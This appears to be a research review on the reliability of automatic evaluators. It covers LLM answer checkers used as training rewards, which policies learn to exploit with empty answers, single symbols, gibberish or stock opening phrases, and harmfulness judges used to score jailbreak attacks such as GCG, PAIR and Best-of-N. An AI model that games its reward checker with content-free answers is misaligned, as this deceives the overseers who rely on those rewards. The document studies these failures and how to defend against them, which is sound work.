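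To find out whether other checkers had the same fault, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten answers with no content and submitted each one as a response to every question in five test sets, 18,252 questions in all. Four of the answers were a blank or a punctuation mark, and six were stock opening phrases in various languages, so any acceptance was a false positive.

| Checker | Kappa with GPT-4o on ordinary answers | Content-free answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one answer on one test set |
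|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.82 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.89 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.72 | 9.7% | 87.0% |

GPT-4o's false positive rate reached just over 35% for answers with no words and 53.6% for an opening phrase. General-Verifier, a small model trained specifically to check answers, accepted a blank answer to 66.8% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems.

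A developer could at least have suspected a problem from General-Verifier's low kappa, but not from Qwen2.5-72B's. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with GPT-4o more closely than the 7-billion-parameter version did, but accepted content-free answers about five times as often.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the policy's answer. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school maths problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

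Giving the checker more computation wasn't a reliable fix either. Having each model reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Why the test sets missed it

A representative test set contains almost no empty answers, because its answers come from a model that is trying to answer the questions. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) defined 14 kinds of answer that contain no real work and found 19 examples among 174,760 responses by a small Qwen model, or about one in 9,200.

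At that rate, a sample of 2,500 answers has a 76% chance of containing none. Even if it contained one and the checker accepted it, the agreement rate would fall by only 0.04 percentage points.

Lyu and colleagues then trained the same small model against seven checkers. They measured the accuracy of six on the policy's own answers, averaging the rates for right and wrong answers, and got 93% to 99%. Policies still learned to exploit some of them. One checker was more accurate than its base model (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard questions policies exploited the checker in all three runs and the base model in only one.

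Training reinforces an empty answer only if the policy writes it and the checker accepts it. Before training, Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the rate at which the policy wrote each kind of answer by the rate at which the checker accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest product. The kind that the checker accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. So a checker that is safe with one policy may not be safe with another that tends to write different kinds of answers.

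These experiments don't show how often the problem arises naturally. Lyu and colleagues had to add content-free answers to the policy's earlier training data, because otherwise it wrote them too rarely for exploitation to begin within 300 steps. It is unclear why the policy in Zhao and colleagues' run didn't need this. Many ordinary solutions begin with a stock phrase, so that policy may only have had to learn to stop after the phrase.

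The average error rate is also a poor guide to how much damage a checker's errors will do. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, but the policy still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, against 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded any answer with a feature the policy could easily produce, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker.

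### Repair with added negatives

Zhao and colleagues repaired a checker by adding examples of empty answers to its training data. They started from 160,000 examples that Su and colleagues had published, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it wrong. Such a sentence typically restates the task without starting to solve it. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples.

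Su and colleagues had already trained a checker from the same base model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, so comparing the two checkers can isolate the effect of the added negatives.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter checker | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with people | Content-free answers accepted, average | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 0.85 | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
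| 160,000 ordinary examples | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same plus 20,000 negatives | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The negatives did not noticeably reduce agreement on ordinary answers. On a public benchmark of difficult verdicts, accuracy rose slightly, from 82.5% to 84.4%.

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training on ordinary examples, before the negatives were added, although the untrained model also had a different prompt. The checker trained only on ordinary examples already accepted almost no content-free answers on four of the five test sets, so the evidence that the negatives help comes almost entirely from the fifth, the open-ended reasoning questions. On those questions, adding the negatives cut the average acceptance rate for content-free answers from 5.2% to 0.7%.

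Huang and colleagues had good results with a checker trained to give its verdict without writing out any reasoning. When they used it as the reward, its verdicts stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's throughout training. They suggest that empty answers can more easily mislead a checker that writes out its reasoning. But Zhao and colleagues' main test also required a bare yes or no from the general-purpose models, and they still often failed, so the specialised training may matter more than the format.

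### Passing a known list

Zhao and colleagues kept their ten test answers out of the repair data, so the low rates don't just show that the checker had memorised them. But six of the ten were opening phrases, and the checker had trained on 20,000 opening sentences. The four answers without words are a harder test of whether the repair generalises, because they look nothing like the added examples. The repaired checker rejected nearly all of those too.

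The test involved more than 180,000 verdicts, which gives a precise error rate for each of the ten answers. It is much weaker evidence about other empty answers, because for that purpose the sample size is ten. If the ten were a random draw from all the failures that training might find, and the checker rejected every one, it could still be vulnerable to up to 26% of those failures, at 95% confidence. The ten were not a random draw, however, because the researchers chose them after seeing one run collapse.

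A published list also becomes less informative over time. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, with one answer of each of their 14 kinds. It accepted one answer on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4%, and the other 12 on none. It may be a better judge than the older models, or its training data may have included the published failures.

Developers should therefore exclude whole kinds of failure from the repair data, not just particular wordings, and report results for the excluded kinds separately. They should also search for new failures after the repair. Gupta and Joshi report that later work found failures beyond the first list, including in repaired checkers. They also point out that Zhao and colleagues tested their repair only offline, on fixed answers, not as the reward in a new training run.

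### A trial training run

The collapsed run was an accident, but a developer can do the same thing on purpose. The developer briefly trains the policy against the checker, then gives the same questions to the versions from before and after training. On some questions, the checker will accept far more of the new answers than of the old ones. The developer samples accepted answers to those questions and has people label them without seeing the checker's verdicts.

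Huang and colleagues monitored their training runs in a similar way, but sampled questions at random. At each saved stage of training, they had the policy answer 1,000 training questions and compared the checker's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts. One checker was an LLM they had fine-tuned for the task, which raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on answers that a rule-based program had rejected. But after about 450 training steps, this checker's rewards surged, while GPT-4o's verdicts showed no such improvement and later worsened sharply. The policy had learned to submit single symbols and long strings of gibberish.

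GPT-4o was good enough to reveal this failure, and its kappa with human judges on ordinary answers was 0.93. But it also accepts some empty answers, so a developer who relies on it could miss a failure that GPT-4o shares with the checker. Human labels are safer, and a trial run doesn't need many of them.

The calculation behind the rule of three gives the number of labels. If the checker's false positive rate is 5%, a 95% chance of seeing at least one false positive among n independently drawn wrong answers requires

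0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

That means 59 labelled wrong answers. If half of the sampled answers are wrong, the developer has to label about 118. When the developer labels only accepted answers, 59 labels give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer if 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. Sampling the questions where acceptance rose most makes a failure easier to find, but the resulting error rate doesn't apply to the policy's answers in general.

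A single trial run can miss the problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed. If each run has a 50% chance of collapsing, it takes five runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one collapse. A trial can also be too short. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the checker failed at around step 450, so a 300-step trial would have missed the failure.

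The developer can make failures more likely to appear by using hard questions. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies with added empty answers exploited the checker in 12 of 21 runs on hard questions and in none of 12 on easy ones. Their training algorithm compares each answer with seven others to the same question. On a hard question, an empty answer that the checker accepts may be the only one in the group to earn a reward, and it then influences the policy about 2.6 times as much as it would on an easy question.

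Even several clean runs don't prove that a checker is safe. One checker that Huang and colleagues used accepted 24% of symbol-only answers in a direct test, but their policy never exploited it. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find the fault. A developer therefore needs to test a checker against the list of known failures, since a particular policy may not find them, and also do a trial run, which can reveal failures that aren't on the list.

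After a repair, the developer should repeat the trial. Lyu and colleagues reran two of their experiments with a rule that rejected the kind of answer the policy had exploited first. In both, the policy began exploiting a different kind, only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

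## Harmfulness judges: accuracy on the outputs of jailbreak attacks

To test a chatbot's safeguards, researchers send it harmful requests, usually disguised by a jailbreak attack, and a judge decides whether each reply is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of replies that the judge flags, or the share of requests with at least one flagged reply. The judge's mistakes therefore directly affect the published result, whereas an answer checker's mistakes change the policy it trains. Flagging harmless replies can inflate the success rate, while missing harmful ones can lower it and make the chatbot look safer than it is.

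Judges also differ in what they count as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, describe a model that responds to a request for fake news with a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the headline is false. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack. Of the 76 papers they reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge model.

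Judges can score well in validation. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Yang Gao (2026) tested the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, on 596 replies that people had labelled to validate it. The classifier agreed with the human majority on 90% of the replies and caught 97% of the harmful ones, and 84% of the replies it flagged were harmful.

### Near-chance accuracy on attack outputs

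*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested the same classifier and three other judges (Llama Guard 3, Aegis Guard and JailJudge) on replies to jailbreak attacks. The attacks used 100 requests drawn at random from HarmBench's 400 and targeted four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

The judged outputs came from five attacks. Direct prompting samples many replies to the unchanged request. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the request so that the model is likely to begin by agreeing. GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's verdicts to guide that search. PAIR has a second LLM rewrite the request after each failure. Best-of-N randomly changes the letters of the request, tries up to 10,000 versions and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

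People rated the replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Instructions that wouldn't work still counted if the model was trying to comply. The researchers labelled 2,370 of the 6,642 replies themselves and paid outside labellers for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

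The main comparison used a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. A different threshold would not have helped much. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.64 for GCG.

### Shifts by attack, model and subject

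Schwinn and colleagues attribute the failures to three differences between validation data and attack outputs. Attacks can produce garbled or unusual text. Each model has its own way of writing, and a judge may have been validated on only a few models. Some subjects are also harder to judge than others; subtle propaganda, for example, is less obvious than explicit violence.

These differences interact. On replies to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's accuracy on one attack will be the same for another model.

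Such an interaction can change which model looks safer. Wan and colleagues ran GCG on two models and had one person label every reply. By those labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3 8B, a difference that chance could easily explain. The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation service gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the moderation service's difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were misinformation. The moderation service flagged 34 harmless Llama 3 replies, nearly all of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

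*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, found a similar dependence on the model. For two of the models it tested, two recent judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30%.

A change in the judge's error rate can also look like the effect of an attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the average share of unsafe replies from eight open models rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack. Suppose 6.4% of replies were harmful in both conditions and the judge caught all of them. The judge would produce roughly these two figures if it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless replies to plain requests and 13% of those to attacks. There is no evidence that this happened, but Maple and colleagues found that LLM judges tended to call safe replies unsafe. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and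 colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them.

### The effect of labelling only flagged replies

Schwinn and colleagues first scored every attack output with a fine-tuned judge from StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark, and had people label only outputs that scored above 0.5. They filtered the outputs because most attempts fail, and labellers would otherwise have spent nearly all their time reading refusals.

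Of the 6,642 replies that passed this filter, people judged 1,437 harmful, so the StrongREJECT model's precision on this collection was about 22%. The paper reports 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but these percentages are evidently swapped, because they contradict its counts and its chart of the ratings, which shows fewer replies at each step from harmless to harmful. The paper also has smaller errors, such as a total of 6,442 labels in one place and "four" attacks in another.

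The four judges were therefore tested only on replies that a fifth judge had rated harmful. Judges tend to make similar mistakes, so this filter removes most of the easy cases. The invented figures below show how large the effect can be.

| | Replies | Harmful | Second judge's errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first judge | 700 | 154 | 44 missed, 330 false alarms | 47% |
| Not flagged by the first judge | 9,300 | 46 | 20 missed, 30 false alarms | 99.5% |
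| All | 10,000 | 200 | 64 missed, 360 false alarms | 96% |

On a balanced selection of the flagged replies, the second judge's accuracy would be about 55%, close to what Schwinn and colleagues found. On all replies, it would be 96%. So their result doesn't mean that judges classify red-teaming outputs at random. But even with 96% accuracy, the second judge would overestimate the attack success rate. It would flag 496 replies, of which 136 are harmful, so the measured rate would be 5% when the real one is 2%.

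Wan and colleagues' annotator labelled all 1,040 replies, 48 of which were successful attacks, so their data show what happens without a filter. The accuracy and precision below are calculated from their counts for five of the eight judges they tested.

| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | Harmless replies flagged (of 992) | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 35 | 45 | 92% | 22% |
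| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 97% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 98% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97% | 82% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 9 | 8 | 98% | 83% |

A judge that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 95%. All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 replies. On the other 112, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was about 80%, which is far above chance but well below its overall accuracy of 97%.

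Judges can also do better than guessing when refusals are removed. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on 330 replies that were not refusals, 73 of which were successful attacks. A recent LLM applying the StrongREJECT rubric, in place of the fine-tuned model, classified 93% of the replies correctly. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, classified 85.5% correctly, but only 65% of the replies it flagged were successful attacks. All the replies came from one model, GPT-4o mini, and none had been selected for looking harmful to a judge.

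### Missed harms

Schwinn and colleagues labelled none of the replies that the StrongREJECT model had judged harmless, so they can't say how many harmful ones it missed. Their study can show that a reported success rate is too high, but not that it is too low.

Checking the unflagged replies takes many labels. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 replies and the judge flags 300, of which 66 (22%) are harmful. If people read 300 of the 9,700 unflagged replies and find nothing harmful, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of unflagged replies that are harmful. The judge could therefore have missed 97 harmful replies, more than the 66 it flagged.

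In some tests, misses outnumber false alarms. The evaluation of the judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) included labels for unflagged replies and initially found 10 false alarms and 74 misses. Reviewers then reread all 84 replies without knowing either earlier verdict. They confirmed 58 of the misses and decided that two of the supposed false alarms were harmful.

A judge can miss every successful attack and still agree with a reference judge on most replies. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had several LLMs sort 900 replies from a Gemma model into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the replies but never used the "compliance" label, which the reference had given to 128 of them. It labelled 96 of those as evasions and 32 as refusals. The reference was another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and probably missed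 some compliant replies itself. From a sample of the same replies, human annotators estimated that 28% were compliant, compared with 15% for the reference.

Counting how often a judge uses each label would expose this failure without any human work, but it would miss a judge that uses each label about as often as it should while assigning labels to the wrong replies.

### Changes of style

The judges in Bin Safi's study did especially badly when a harmful answer was written as fiction or history. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) had already tested the effect of style directly by having an LLM rewrite 100 labelled replies, half of them harmful, each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the judges' verdicts, and their labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. Any change of more than one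 percentage point in a judge's accuracy must therefore have come from the wording.

| Judge | Harmful replies missed, original wording | Harmful replies missed, as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

With 50 harmful replies, each one counts for two percentage points, so Llama Guard 3's change is too small to be meaningful. The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the story versions, compared with 6 of the originals. Bulleted lists made little difference to any judge.

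The HarmBench classifier would report a 64% success rate for an attack that always elicited harmful stories, and 86% for one that always elicited the same content as lists. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that presentation had an even stronger effect when judges chose the safer of two sources. Apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%.

Eiras and colleagues changed only the style of the replies, so they can attribute changes in accuracy to style, but they used rewritten text instead of the outputs of new attacks. Schwinn and colleagues used real attack outputs, in which style, content and selection all vary together. Half the replies were harmful in both studies, and Llama Guard 3 scored 92% on Eiras and colleagues' original replies, so balancing the data can't by itself explain Schwinn and colleagues' near-chance results. The filter,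 the attacks and the labelling rules are all possible causes, and their data can't separate them.

### Correcting the attack success rate

Schwinn and colleagues propose multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision on its outputs. If an attack had a reported rate of 80% and the judge's precision was 20%, the corrected rate would be 16%. A second attack with a reported rate of 40% and a precision of 60% would have a corrected rate of 24%, making it the better attack. In one of their comparisons, the best-of-N attack had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate.

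Best-of-N is prone to this because, like best-of-N sampling from a policy, it gives the grader many chances to make a mistake.

Multiplying by precision is only correct if each request counted as a success has one flagged reply. An attack often produces several, and it has succeeded if any of them is really harmful. At a precision of 22%, if flagged replies are independent, the chance that at least one is really harmful rises from 22% with one flagged reply to 53% with three and 92% with ten. The correction could therefore understate the success of an attack that gets many flagged replies to the same request. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

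But flagged replies to the same request are rarely independent. Suppose precision is 40% on half of the requests and 4% on the other half, which still averages 22%. The chance that ten flagged replies to a request include a real success falls from 92% to 66%. If the judge is always right about some requests and always wrong about the rest, ten flagged replies are no more likely than one to include a real success. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found a tendency of this kind. Nearly all of one judge's positive verdicts on the 20 hardest requests were false.

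A safer method is to have people read the flagged replies to each request until they find a harmful one. If precision is 22% and errors are independent, this takes 4.5 readings on average for a request with many flagged replies.

Precision also says nothing about misses. The number of harmful replies that a judge flags equals the number it flags times its precision, and also the real number of harmful replies times its recall. So

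real rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

Yang Gao's figures for the HarmBench classifier correct a reported rate of 10% to 8.6%. Another judge in the same test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a precision of 94% but a recall of only 17%. For that judge, multiplying 10% by precision alone gives 9.4%, while the full formula, which also accounts for recall, gives 54%.

The developer has to measure the judge's precision and recall on the attack and model in question. The HarmBench classifier had 97% recall in Yang Gao's study, whose figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of harmless replies. At those rates, its precision would be only 24% if 5% of replies were harmful. In Wan and colleagues' data, where just under 5% were harmful, its recall was 56%, but its precision was 82% because it flagged only 0.6% of the harmless replies. Using either study's figures to correct the other's results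 would give badly wrong estimates.

### Agreement among judges

A developer without human labels might trust a verdict when several judges agree on it. To test this, Schwinn and colleagues gave each reply a concordance score. If a share p of the judges call it harmful, the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With four judges, a unanimous verdict gets an agreement score of 1, a three-to-one split 0.19, and an even split 0. These agreement scores were averaged for each request and compared with the judges' accuracy. For several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The judges' average numerical scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

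The filter probably makes agreement look less useful than it is, because it keeps the harmless replies that one judge misclassified, and other judges are likely to misclassify these too. In Wan and colleagues' unfiltered data, the eight judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong on at most seven of 928 replies, but most of the 928 were easy rejections. Of the ten replies that all eight judges accepted, between one and four were not real successes.

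Agreement is therefore good evidence that an obvious refusal is harmless, but weak evidence that a suspicious reply is harmful.

### ReliableBench and JudgeStressTest

Schwinn and colleagues published two test sets. ReliableBench, for testing attacks and chatbots, keeps the 41 of their 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate, so that judging errors distort the results less. JudgeStressTest, for testing judges, contains 971 replies that at most one of the four judges classified correctly.

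The judges seem to largely share the mistakes in JudgeStressTest. If four judges with an accuracy of 55% made independent errors, about 24% of replies would qualify for the set, but the set's 971 replies are 35% of the balanced data. Schwinn and colleagues also held out each judge in turn and checked it on the replies that all the others got wrong. Three of the judges were right on only 17% to 30% of these. A new judge that does well on JudgeStressTest has probably avoided some common mistakes, but its score doesn't estimate its accuracy in use, because the set contains almost nothing that the old judges got right.

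On ReliableBench, a subset of 41 of the 100 requests, the judges' average accuracy was 70%, up from 57% on all 100 (or 53%, according to a figure caption). Part of the rise may be luck, because the researchers apparently used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. With about 27 replies per request in the balanced data, picking the 41 best-scoring requests would raise the measured accuracy by roughly 5 to 9 points even if every request were equally hard.

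Keeping only requests that are easy to judge also changes what the benchmark measures, since it excludes subjects that attackers have no reason to avoid. In Wan and colleagues' data, most of the harmful Llama 3 outputs that the HarmBench classifier missed were misinformation. Dropping misinformation requests would improve the classifier's accuracy, but a model that readily wrote fake news would then look as safe as one that refused.

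The smaller set also gives a less precise success rate. With 41 requests, a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with 10 for the full 100. A developer could instead keep all the requests, report the easy and hard ones separately, and use the human labels for the hard ones.
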